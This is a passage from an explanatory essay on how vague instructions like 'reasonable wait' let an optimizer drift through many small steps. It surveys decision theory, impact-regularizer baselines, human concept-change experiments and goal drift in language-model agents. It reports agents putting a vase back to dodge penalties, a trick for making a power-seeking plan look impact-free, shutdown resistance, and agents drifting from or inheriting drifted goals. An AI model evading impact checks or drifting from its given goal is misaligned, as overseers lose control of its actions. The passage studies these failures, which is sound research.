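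The all-or-nothing result depends on assuming that the line is equally likely to be anywhere in the zone. A more natural assumption is that the line is unlikely to be near the edges. Suppose its probability rises steadily from zero at 5 minutes to a peak halfway through the zone, then falls steadily to zero at 30. The first few steps into the zone are then nearly safe, and with L = 1,000 the expected total is highest at about 6.5 minutes, just inside the zone.

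The kind of loss makes a bigger difference. Suppose that, instead of one large loss, the optimizer loses 5 for each step beyond the line, so the aim is partly comparative. The expected loss from the next step is 5 times the chance that it ends beyond the line. This chance reaches one in five at the step from 9.9 to 10 minutes, where the expected loss equals the gain of 1, so the optimizer should stop at about 10 minutes. It also has no reason to continue after half an hour, because each further step would gain 1 and lose 5.

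The calculation for the single loss disagrees with Elson's advice because Elson asks whether a stopping point might be the best one, while the calculation also includes how much the optimizer loses if it isn't. With L = 1,000, stopping at 12 minutes yields 100 if the line is there or higher, but −900 on 70 of the 250 possible lines, for an average of −180. Stopping at 5 minutes is best on only one of the 250 lines, but on the others it misses at most 249 units of savings. A stop in the middle of the zone is therefore a gamble of the kind Elson makes an exception for. His advice suits aims like the self-torturer's, where a near miss does little harm on either side.

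### Choosing when there is no fact about the line

Averaging is natural for an epistemicist, who can treat the line's position like any other unknown fact. It is less obvious that a supervaluationist may average. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) develops a theory on which agents shouldn't average over indeterminate possibilities.

His main example uses an imaginary machine called the Cabinet, which Peter van Inwagen invented. Alpha enters it and Omega comes out, so changed that it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Beforehand, Alpha can invest about $100, which will bring Omega thousands, or spend the money on a last party. Alpha cares only about himself. Williams gives the results these values:

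| Alpha's choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega isn't Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Have the party | 10 | −90 |

If the machine had a 50% chance of destroying Alpha, investing would be worth 0 on average and the party −40, so he should invest. If it is instead indeterminate who Omega is, then on Williams's theory Alpha may do whatever is best on at least one way of settling the question, so he may invest or have the party. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, and the probability of each option equals the share of ways of settling the question that make it best.

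Williams doesn't claim to prove that people should act this way, but he gives a reason to take the idea seriously. If Alpha never invested, however much Omega stood to gain, he would be treating Omega as someone else, and if he always invested, however little the gain, he would be treating Omega as himself. He could invest only when the sum was large enough, but Williams thinks that policy fits epistemicism or degrees of truth, so the theory of vagueness affects the advice.

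Suppose a patient is on the border between life and death, and a doctor can give him an expensive, excellent treatment, a cheap, mediocre one, or none. If the doctor simply didn't know whether he was alive, the mediocre treatment might be a good compromise. But if it is indeterminate whether he is alive, Williams's theory forbids the mediocre treatment, because the expensive one is best if he is alive, no treatment is best if he isn't, and the mediocre one is best in neither case.

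On the help desk with L = 1,000, this theory lets the optimizer stop at any wait from 5 to 29.9 minutes. Randomize gives each of these waits a 1 in 250 chance, so the average wait is about 17.5 minutes. An epistemicist would calculate an expected total of about −344 for this policy, compared with 30 for stopping at 5 minutes.

With L = 400 the result is more alarming. If the line is below 22 minutes, as 170 of the 250 lines are, running on to 62 minutes is better than stopping at the line. The optimizer therefore has at least a 68% chance of making callers wait over an hour. Stopping at 5 minutes is impermissible on the theory, because it is not best on any line. Elson's argument also fails here, because the best result might be a wait far outside the borderline zone.

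### Choices that bind later ones

Williams's theory has to prevent agents from contradicting themselves. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. Cancelling is best if Omega isn't Alpha. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he ends up with half his money and no investment, which is worse than never investing, whoever Omega is. Williams answers that once Alpha has acted, he should disregard every way of settling whether Omega is Alpha that would make that act wrong.

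Applied to a sorites series, this rule makes each approval count towards the next. Suppose the manager judges the waits in order under Randomize, starting from 5 minutes. When she has approved 20 minutes, 100 of the 250 lines are still possible, and the next wait is reasonable on 99 of them. She therefore has a 99% chance of approving it, even though her chance of getting that far was only 40%. Half the time she reaches 17.5 minutes or more, whereas a manager who decided afresh at each step would usually refuse before 7.

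Williams is impressed that the theory explains the pressure people feel to keep giving the same verdict. He concedes that the chances late in the series may be too high. The theory also doesn't fit reports that people who finally switch then take back their last few verdicts. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to his theory and defends the view that rationality has no requirements that essentially link one time to another.

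Under the theory, Alpha may also choose at random, but he may not choose to let a coin decide. Flipping a coin is worth 55 if Omega is Alpha, less than investing, and −95 if he isn't, less than the party. This distinction seems hard to apply to scheduling software, which can choose at random only by using something like a coin.

### Adding up over the possible lines

Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, gives a counterexample to Williams's rule. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet and must choose whether the person who comes out will receive $20,000, receive $1, or watch her brother receive $100,000. She would value her brother's gain as much as her own if she were there to see it, but she hates him and otherwise wants him to stay poor. If the person who comes out is Alice, the brother's $100,000 is best. If not, $20,000 and $1 are equally good and better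 than the brother's $100,000, because Alice doesn't care how much money a stranger gets. Choosing $1 is therefore among the best options on one way of settling whether that person is Alice, so Williams's rule permits it. But it is absurd to choose $1 when $20,000 is at least as good either way and better if that person is Alice.

Bales concludes that an agent should never choose an option if another is at least as good on every way of making the agent's aim precise and better on at least one. This leaves open whether the agent may compromise by choosing an option that isn't best on any of them. Bales suggests two principles and stays neutral between them. One forbids such compromises. Under the other, the agent adds up each option's value across all the ways of making the aim precise and chooses the option with the highest total.

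For the help desk with L = 1,000, the first principle permits any stop from 5 minutes to 29.9, as Elson does. The second gives the same result as the expected-value calculation, because a sum over 250 equally weighted lines is 250 times the average. A supervaluationist who adds up values will therefore stop at 5 minutes, as an epistemicist would.

For an agent acting on someone else's instruction, adding up seems the better policy. If callers wait 25 minutes and the manager complains, the agent has a poor defence in saying that 25 minutes is reasonable on some ways of drawing the line, because a much shorter wait would have been safe on all of them. Philosophers haven't settled the general question of what to do when it is indeterminate what one morally ought to do. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) surveys three kinds of view and thinks it is too early to tell which is right.

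### Whether anyone should want something vague for its own sake

All these calculations assume that crossing the line matters in itself. If the manager's real concern is precise, such as the number of callers who hang up, then L is zero and the optimizer only has to balance hang-ups against savings. "Reasonable" would then be a rough way of referring to that concern, and the puzzle about where it stops applying would disappear.

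Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, asks whether it is ever rational to want something vague for its own sake. Andrew Bacon, whose theory Spencer criticises, thinks it isn't. The example of pain seems to support Bacon. Suppose a sensation is a borderline pain and we already know exactly how much it hurts. It would be bizarre to hope that it doesn't count as a pain. That hope could be satisfied if the sensation hurt less or if the threshold for "pain" were higher, and nobody sensible cares about the threshold. Spencer stops short of calling such a desire irrational, but thinks a strong case can be made that pain matters only if it is precise.

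Spencer thinks other things matter even if they are vague. In an example from Miriam Schoenfield, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. Suppose he looks at his phone for 30 seconds, a borderline case. Even if he knows exactly how long he looked away and how risky it was, he may still worry that he mistreated her, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Spencer makes similar points about whether someone consented to being touched and whether a belief is true.

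The help desk could be like either case. Suppose the manager knows what the staff cost and how many callers hang up and complain when the wait is 12 minutes. If she doesn't also care whether 12 minutes is "reasonable", her aim is like the wish to avoid pain, and it is better for her to give the optimizer those figures than the word "reasonable". But if she has promised callers a reasonable wait, she may also care whether she has kept her promise, and she can't tell that from the figures alone.

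A vague aim may have no precise aim underneath it. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, observes that economists' standard theory of choice treats people as if their attitudes were precise, when they are often fuzzy. A manager may mind hang-ups without having an exact rate at which she would trade them for money. The optimizer would then have to guess a number, such as 5 units per step, and the 10-minute stopping point would be no more exact than that guess.

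## Checks against the last state, the starting point and a fixed limit

Whoever sets up the scheduling software has to choose a baseline to compare each new wait with, and that choice largely determines how far the wait can drift.

### Four checks on the help desk

Suppose the optimizer proposes all 600 cuts in a row, and a check accepts or refuses each one. Here are four checks that a manager might plausibly choose:

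| What the check compares with | Rule | Cuts accepted | Final wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous state | at most 0.1 minute longer | 600 | 62 |
| The starting state | at most 5 minutes longer | 50 | 7 |
| A fixed cap | at most 10 minutes in total | 80 | 10 |
| The state at the last renewal, every 30 steps | at most 5 minutes longer | 600 | 62 |

The first check treats all neighbouring waits alike, so it accepts everything.

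The fourth check is easier to misjudge, because it has the same 5-minute allowance as the second. The baseline moves from 2 minutes to 5 at step 30, then to 8 at step 60, and so on. Each period adds only 3 minutes, so every change passes, and after 20 periods callers wait over an hour. A company that compares each year's figures only with last year's uses this kind of check.

Renewing the baseline less often slows the drift but doesn't limit how far the wait can drift. If the baseline is renewed after every 100 proposals, the check accepts the first 50 in each period and refuses the other 50. The wait then grows by 5 minutes per period and reaches 32 minutes after 600 proposals. The total drift is limited only if the allowances shrink quickly enough. For example, a manager could set each allowance to half the remaining distance to 10 minutes, but that amounts to setting a 10-minute cap.

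Comparing with the starting point and using a fixed cap both stop the drift, but they give different results when the starting point is unusual. Suppose the manager installs the software during a bad month, when callers wait 20 minutes. An allowance of 5 minutes above the starting wait would permit waits of up to 25 minutes. With a 10-minute cap, the software couldn't make any cuts until the wait fell below 10 minutes.

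They also differ when something other than the optimizer lengthens the wait. Suppose a product recall brings in so many calls that the wait rises from 2 minutes to 8 before any cuts. That rise already exceeds a 5-minute allowance measured from the start, although the optimizer has done nothing. The manager could instead compare the wait with what it would have been without the optimizer, but the same allowance would then permit a 13-minute wait. That comparison leaves out delays the optimizer didn't cause, but it shows little about whether callers are getting a reasonable service.

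### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers who design reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can, face the same choice. They can reward an agent for carrying a box across a room, but they can't list everything it shouldn't damage on the way. One remedy is to make the agent pay for changing the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

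reward = specified reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how much the two states differ and λ sets the price of the difference.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines in small simulated grid worlds. In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent tries to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible. With two of the three measures of difference they tested, an agent penalized for departures from the *starting state* therefore took the plate off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi.

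The *inaction baseline* compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. It fixes the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But it creates a problem in another environment, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an unbroken vase counts as a difference, and the agent keeps receiving a penalty for it. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

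To prevent this, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and has no reason to move it back. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents using this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour.

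Turner and colleagues call their own method attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a set of extra goals, and for each one it estimates how well it could still achieve that goal after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best the agent can expect to do on goal i if it takes action a in state s. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough. The full method passed all five of the authors' tests. A version that used the starting state blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and a version that used the inaction baseline put the vase back.

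So this research came to favour a baseline closely related to the one that fails worst at the help desk, partly because its tests concern different harms. The vase breaks at one moment, and in another world one push leaves the box stuck in a corner. None of the tests involves hundreds of steps that look harmless but together do harm.

Turner and colleagues also point out that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Using the starting state means assuming that things were well arranged at the start. Using the stepwise baseline means assuming that people and other processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does, which would make the latest state as good a reference point as any. At the help desk, that assumption is wrong unless callers or the manager push back after each cut.

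### What a stepwise penalty does to the wait

A penalty works slightly differently from a check that accepts or refuses each cut. Suppose the optimizer earns 1 unit for each cut and loses 5 units for each minute it adds to the wait, compared with doing nothing at that step. The penalty for each cut is 0.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.5, so the optimizer makes all 600.

The penalty does account for the full drift, since the penalties for the individual cuts add up to 300, the same as for adding the whole hour at once. But every cut carries the same penalty, so the optimizer makes either all of the cuts or none, as would a manager who minds every extra six seconds equally. At 15 units a minute, it makes none. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar pattern in environments that react strongly to everything an agent does, where a heavy penalty stops the agent from acting and a light one doesn't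 prevent the harm.

A penalty that grew with the wait would make the optimizer stop partway, but someone would have to decide which lengths of wait to penalize heavily.

Some measures of difference would miss the problem whatever baseline they used. Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. One version penalizes only changes that nobody can undo. If the help desk can always hire its staff back, that version penalizes neither a single cut nor all 600 together. But an hour's wait is unreasonable even if the manager could end it next month.

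### When the last step becomes the default

Two years later, in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) described what she considers a fundamental problem with the stepwise baseline. Once an agent has acted, the consequences become part of what happens by default. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it, because the open door is then the default.

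Her second example is worse. A car speeds up on a straight road, and if it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. Forecasting future effects, as both research groups recommend, penalizes the agent for the likely collision when it speeds up, whether or not it later brakes. When it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent gets no further penalty for that and would probably be penalized for stopping.

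The help desk can get stuck in the same way. Once the wait has reached 62 minutes, a check that limits the size of each change in both directions would reject a direct return to 2 minutes, even though it allowed the wait to rise by the same amount in smaller steps.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which would probably crash if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road could spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the default is a crash. Similarly, if software that writes a weekly rota did nothing, nobody would answer the phones, so even a rota that makes callers wait an hour would look like an improvement.

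Vika prefers to use the inaction baseline and give the agent a continuing reward for every state in which the task stays done, so that it has no incentive to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward could encourage the agent to ignore other harms and to resist being switched off. They also object that not every task has a finished state, and cutting costs is one that doesn't.

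If that kind of reward isn't available, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. She assumes that rewards are rare, but the help desk optimizer earns one with every cut. Its baseline would restart each time, and the check would again compare each wait with the one before.

### A budget for the whole course of action

Turner had considered something closer to a total limit in a 2018 blog post, *Towards a new impact measure*. The agent measures impact in units of some tiny action, such as making one paperclip, and has a budget of N units. Any plan whose steps add up to more than N units scores worse than doing nothing. If one cut at the help desk is one unit and N is 50, no plan with 51 cuts is worth carrying out, which is the same limit as a 5-minute allowance measured from the start.

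Adding up the penalties within a plan isn't enough if the agent replans at every step. In the post's example, each press of a button carries a penalty of 0.1, and the expected gain is 0.5. The agent never plans more than five presses, but if it keeps being unlucky and each new plan ignores past penalties, it goes on pressing until it revises its expectations. Turner proposes carrying the penalties from past steps into every new plan.

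His record does reset to zero at the end of each "epoch", which makes it a renewed baseline. He avoids the problem this causes by making the epoch very long, suggesting 100 years. An epoch of 30 steps with a budget of 50 would fail exactly as the fourth check does.

In the original version of the measure, dividing an action into smaller steps could also raise the penalty without limit, according to a later comment on the post. The comment reports a new formula that gives about the same penalty however the actions are divided. The check against the previous state has the opposite fault, because it blocks a jump from 2 minutes to 62 but allows the same change in 600 steps. Measuring from the start avoids both faults, because the change is 60 minutes either way.

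A commenter on the post describes a trick that defeats even a running total. An agent that needs 100 steps to seize control first builds a device that delays it by one step whenever it acts. Acting then leaves it as well placed as doing nothing would, so each step of the plan seems to have no impact and the total stays at zero. The help desk's total would also be wrong if the steps were measured badly, so it is safer to measure the wait itself than to add up estimates of how much each cut lengthened it.

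The budget can drift as well. Turner proposes starting with a small budget, N, and raising it slowly until the agent is useful, but he accepts the criticism that this invites abuse through greedy human reasoning. A manager with a 10-minute cap is similarly tempted to raise it whenever somebody asks for 10.1 minutes. She can protect the cap by comparing each proposed cap with the original instead of the current one.

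*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation by adjusting the weight on caution while the agent is running, with guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. These guarantees depend on how people identify an undesirable outcome. An overseer who judged each wait only against the previous one would never record an undesirable outcome, even as the wait grew to 62 minutes.

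### What a precise limit costs

A 10-minute cap works because software can detect that a step from 10 minutes to 10.1 exceeds it. The exact number is arbitrary, but the approximate range isn't, since a cap of 4 minutes would waste savings and one of 35 would allow waits that are clearly too long.

One drawback of a fixed limit is that the optimizer will use all of it. Ten minutes will become the usual wait rather than the longest, so the manager should pick a limit she could accept every day.

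A precise limit applies to a particular measurement. If a 10-minute cap applies to the average wait, half the callers could wait 1 minute and the other half 19. If it applies to each call, the software could cut people off after 9.9 minutes. The manager wouldn't call either arrangement reasonable, and that vague word rules out tricks she didn't foresee. She can use the number to control the software and the word to judge the result.

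Wright also argued that the purpose of vague words such as "heap" and "child" can be a reason not to make them precise. He says stress diseases may be more common in highly concentrated populations, but he doubts this would still be true if "highly concentrated" were given an exact numerical definition. Similarly, unreasonable waits probably drive customers away, but nothing special need happen at 10 minutes. Where a line is unavoidable, as with the voting age, he thinks people feel that drawing it is artificial and absurd.

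These are good reasons not to redefine "reasonable" as "at most 10 minutes", but weaker reasons not to add a cap to the instruction. Voting ages are artificial, but people accept them and still use the word "adult" in the ordinary way.

Economic theory offers little reason to use vague words. The full abstract of Lipman's *Why is Language Vague?* (2025) is "I don't know." In his model, a speaker knows something, such as a person's height, and a listener hears one word and then acts. Both want the same result. He calls a word vague if the speaker uses it at random, so that the listener can't tell exactly which heights it covers. If this way of speaking gives the best possible result, every word the speaker might choose at a given height must work equally well. She could therefore always use the same word for that height, so a precise language does at least as well.

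In his example, someone has to pick out Mr X at an airport after hearing one of two words. The best code uses one word for heights below the median and the other for heights above it, and the listener approaches the shortest or the tallest person depending on the word. With two other people there and heights spread evenly, the listener finds Mr X about 58% of the time. Another stable arrangement, in which one word covers middle heights and the other covers both extremes, succeeds 43% of the time.

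Lipman also responds to some obvious defences of vagueness. People who can't see heights exactly can still be precise about what they believe. If "tall" means something different for babies and basketball players, each group can have its own cut-off. Perhaps cut-offs are hard to remember, but someone would still have to explain why a vague meaning is easier. He thinks the model must be missing something about the limits of human reasoning, not that people should stop using vague words.

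That leaves a fairly strong case for using a number in instructions to software, since a program can easily store a cut-off. But the help desk doesn't fit the model perfectly. Lipman assumes shared interests and cites work in which a noisy message helps when interests differ. Here they do differ, because the optimizer pursues only savings and the manager also cares about callers. Still, it is hard to see how a vaguer order would help her against an optimizer that treats every doubtful case as permitted.

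### Who should choose the number

Caps of 8 and 12 minutes both fall in the borderline zone, and the difference matters to people who have no say in the choice. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone can't settle questions like this. They use "vagueness" in a broader sense than the lack of a sharp line, to mean that people have no agreed categories for saying whether an AI system is safe.

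They distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where an agent doesn't yet know some feature of its environment that it needs to know to behave well, from *normative indeterminacy*, where no prior standard or consensus exists. An optimizer could reduce normative uncertainty by studying callers, but that can't remove indeterminacy because there is no standard yet to discover.

The term "hard choice" comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if neither is better, they aren't equal, and it may still matter a great deal which one a person picks. Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups whose members have different interests and different amounts of power. Short waits benefit callers and low costs benefit the company, and there may be no common scale for comparing the two. Dobbe and colleagues think developers should give the people affected ways to help set the criteria and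 object to them later, rather than make such choices on their behalf.

Consulting callers could give the manager a better reason than her budget for choosing 8 minutes over 15, though it wouldn't show that 10 minutes is right and 10.1 is wrong. Their objections would also be useful after she had chosen. Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as feedback that differs from any earlier input and challenges the basis of the existing agreement. If the wait had reached 25 minutes, the software's log would contain 230 approvals and no refusals, but a first-time caller would know nothing about them.

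## How people and AI systems behave along a series of small changes

A manager who has approved 230 cuts in a row, bringing the wait to 25 minutes, may have gradually come to think that such a wait is reasonable. Or her standard may have stayed the same, and she never noticed that the wait had exceeded it. Showing her the original 2-minute wait beside the current 25 should make her object if she only failed to notice, but if her standard has changed, she may approve the 25 anyway. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on both possibilities, though with colours, faces and jars of coins rather than instructions.

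### Naming colours in order

Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization*, ran a laboratory experiment close to the forced march. People categorized coloured squares that passed gradually from green to blue, or from yellow to orange. The experimenters were looking for hysteresis, the tendency of a first verdict to persist. With hysteresis, someone who starts at the green end calls more of the squares "green" than someone who starts at the blue end.

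They mainly found the reverse, which they call enhanced contrast. People who started from green stopped calling the squares "green" early, so a borderline square was more likely to be called "green" by someone who had started from blue. This happened when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about a single name. It didn't happen when they only matched colours, which suggests that the effect comes from how people use the words, not how they see the squares.

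If the same were true of waits, a manager led upward from 5 minutes would refuse sooner than one led downward from 30. The order of the cases would then slightly counteract the drift.

Égré and colleagues explain the effect with the strict and tolerant verdicts of Cobreros and colleagues. In the help desk example, those verdicts can produce either order effect. If the manager's line again falls after 17 minutes, waits up to 16.9 minutes are strictly reasonable and waits from 17.2 minutes are strictly unreasonable. If she keeps a verdict only while it is strictly true, she drops "reasonable" at 17 minutes as waits lengthen and drops "unreasonable" at 17.1 as they shorten. She switches early in both directions, which is enhanced contrast. If she keeps a verdict while it is tolerantly true, she drops "reasonable" only at 17.2 as waits lengthen and "unreasonable" only at 16.9 as they shorten,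 which is hysteresis. The experiment therefore suggests that people going along a row apply the old word fairly strictly.

In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, Raffman describes an experiment in which ordinary speakers showed both hysteresis and enhanced contrast when only the order of the cases changed. The same person may show both effects, switching early on the way from green to blue and then, on the way back, still saying "blue" about squares she called green a minute earlier. Contextualists rely on this backward spread of "blue."

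Raffman argues that if colours are what colour words name, and people apply those words differently depending on the order in which they see the colours, then colours can't be physical or otherwise objective. The data don't establish this if Åkerman is right that a speaker's use of a word on one occasion can differ from what the word is true of. For the help desk, it is enough that people's use of words depends on order, since an optimizer needs only the manager's approval.

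### Concepts that widen and narrow

A series of seven experiments changed how common the cases were and left their order random. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested 342 Harvard students, not counting the few they excluded:

| Study | People | What they judged | What changed | Effect on later verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots, purple to blue | blue dots became rare | more dots called blue |
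| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | the same, after a clear warning | more dots called blue |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | the same, with orders to be consistent and a bonus for some | more dots called blue |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | blue dots became rare gradually or abruptly | more dots called blue |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | blue dots became common | fewer dots called blue |
| 6 | 48 | 800 computer-generated faces | threatening faces became rare | more faces called threats |
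| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | unethical proposals became rare | more ambiguous proposals rejected |

In the first study, each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For the first group, half of the dots came from the bluer half of the range throughout. For the second group, that share fell from 50% to 6% between trial 200 and trial 351. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The first group's answers hardly changed.

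Levari and colleagues think people judge each case by comparing it with recent ones. When most recent dots are purple, a dot between blue and purple looks blue. The students thus resembled the help-desk check that updates its baseline every 30 steps, though they did not know they were updating theirs.

Most of these studies describe the opposite of the manager's situation. If an excellent help desk made long waits rare, she would start to find medium waits unreasonable. Drift makes long waits common, so the fifth experiment is the relevant one. When the share of bluer dots rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a middling dot blue. Similarly, a manager who marks individual calls as "too long" might stop marking 14-minute waits once half of the calls last about that long. Only 22 people took part in that study, so it is fairly weak evidence about managers.

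The shift appeared in the middle of the range. At the end of the experiment, people still called the bluest dots blue and the most purple ones not blue. If waiting times work the same way, a moving standard could lead the manager to accept borderline waits but wouldn't make an hour's wait seem reasonable. The comparison is imperfect because the colours always came from the same range, whereas the range of waits at the help desk moves. After a year of cuts, no caller waits 2 minutes any more.

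The task in the seventh study comes closest to judging whether something is "reasonable". Students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected short proposals for experiments. Levari and colleagues had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using scores from several hundred online raters. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them that it relieves itching, and record their reaction. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, which shows that standards can shift in ethical judgments as well as visual ones.

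### Warnings, instructions and sudden changes

The same experiments tested some remedies. Telling students beforehand that blue dots would become less common didn't prevent the effect, and neither did telling them to give a dot the same answer if they saw it again. The coefficient that Levari and colleagues use to measure the shift was 21.98 without the instruction to be consistent and 27.84 with it. It fell to 15.34 when students got that instruction and the five most consistent also stood to win $10 each. The bonus was small and most students could expect not to get it, so we don't know what a larger or likelier reward would do.

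Study 4 separates the two explanations of the manager's approvals most directly. If people accept a change only because it is too gradual to notice, a sudden change should alert them. The share of bluer dots fell in stages for some students and dropped from 50% to 6% at once for others. Students' standards shifted by nearly the same amount in both groups (15.92 and 15.26), and the difference could easily be due to chance. This favours the view that people's standards move with their surroundings, whether the surroundings change gradually or suddenly.

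The study doesn't rule out a modest advantage for gradual change. It divided 37 people among three groups, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.96 to 5.34. The upper end is about a third of the whole effect. A sudden drop in how often blue dots appear is also harder to notice than a sudden jump in one quantity, such as a wait that goes from 2 minutes to 25 overnight.

### When the effect disappears or reverses

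Visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among other objects, find the opposite shift. People miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe this as a more conservative criterion, since observers become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas Levari's students became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. One likely reason for the difference is feedback. A searcher can find out that she missed a target, but nobody could tell the students whether a bluish-purple dot was "really" blue, and Levari and colleagues say such questions have no objectively correct answers. A manager judging whether a wait is reasonable is in the students' position, unless she treats callers' complaints as feedback.

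The effect also varies between people. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research in which some people, particularly older adults, didn't show it. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites other findings that social context determines whether it appears. Both are reasons to be cautious about a result from students at one university.

FORRT, a project that promotes replication, lists the 2018 paper among those that still need to be replicated with new data. In a March 2026 comment there, Lukas Roeseler reports that he reproduced Study 1 easily because it was thoroughly documented, and mentions an unsuccessful attempt by a student he supervised. Reproducing a result from the original materials checks the analysis, but it can't show that managers, or even other students, would behave the same way.

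Enhanced contrast and the effect in Study 5 seem to conflict, because the first makes a manager refuse earlier and the second makes her accept more. Both may happen because people compare each case with recent ones. If so, a wait that keeps growing looks long next to the shorter waits they have just seen, so they refuse it early. If the wait then stays at 12 minutes for months, 12 minutes becomes the comparison and 12.1 looks normal. The manager's resistance would then depend on how quickly the cuts follow one another relative to how long she remembers earlier waits, and she would resist less if the optimizer paused between cuts. Researchers could test this conjecture by varying the pauses.

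### Gradual inflation and slippery slopes

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman's 2009 experiments are the best-known evidence that gradual change escapes notice. Participants acted as auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of how much money was in jars of coins. They were more willing to accept inflated estimates when the inflation had grown over many rounds than when it had appeared all at once.

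The auditing task resembles the help desk more closely than the dot task does, because one quantity rises steadily and the judge has to approve or refuse each value. The result conflicts with the fourth dot study, where speed made no detectable difference. This may be because an auditor who sees a sequence of amounts can hardly miss a jump, while a student who sees random dots can easily miss a change in their frequency.

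The auditors' greater acceptance of gradual inflation doesn't by itself show that they failed to notice it. An auditor who compares each estimate only with the previous one would accept gradual inflation even if she remembered every figure. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to show her the first and last estimates side by side and ask her to judge again. An independent replication would also be useful, because Harvard University later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies.

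In 2011, Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford studied slippery slope arguments, which object to an acceptable first step because it will lead to an unacceptable last one. They hold that these arguments, which many textbooks treat as fallacies, can be good when the slide is likely enough and its end bad enough. They propose that the slide happens because putting a borderline case into a category can extend the category's boundary, which makes the next case easier to include. Their experiments link how strong people find such an argument to how similar its first and last cases are.

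On this account, each of the manager's approvals moves her standard a little further. The colour experiments suggest otherwise, since people who had been saying "green" became quicker to stop saying it. But naming colours doesn't involve treating people fairly, whereas managers, judges and ethics boards feel bound by precedent. If the manager let one team go down to a 12-minute wait, the next team can ask why 12.1 is different. It's plausible that in such cases each approval makes the next more likely, even though this didn't happen with colour names.

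### Goal drift in AI agents

Researchers who test AI agents use "goal drift" to mean more than gradual change through small steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define it as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline, either because the environment offers competing goals or because the agent has been pursuing another goal as a means to its own. They gave each agent an explicit goal in its standing instructions and then put it under pressure.

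All of the tested agents drifted to some degree. They drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the environment pushed them towards a different goal. The amount of drift also varied widely between models. In the hardest setting, the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes).

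The agents in these tests had explicit goals, so they didn't need to decide where a vague word stops applying, as they would in a sorites series. A high drift score can also come from one abrupt change of course instead of many small ones. More relevantly, Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to pattern-matching as their context grows, and that this contributes to the drift. An agent that continues the pattern in its record will treat a log of 200 staffing cuts as a reason to make another, whatever its original instruction was.

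Later work with the same code supports this worry. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models mostly resisted the pressures of the original test, but often adopted the drift when their record began with the actions of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A strong model that replaces an older scheduling program at a help desk could inherit that program's habits in the same way, by reading its log.

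A longer run doesn't necessarily mean more drift of this kind. The same paper cites Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents manage a vending machine, as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of over 20 million tokens. But an agent might fail this way because it misread one delivery date and never recovered, not because it drifted in small steps.

### Acting on context instead of the instruction

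Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, stopped agents partway through simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with the meaningless text "xxxx", kept the record of earlier actions, and told the agents they could ask for clarification.

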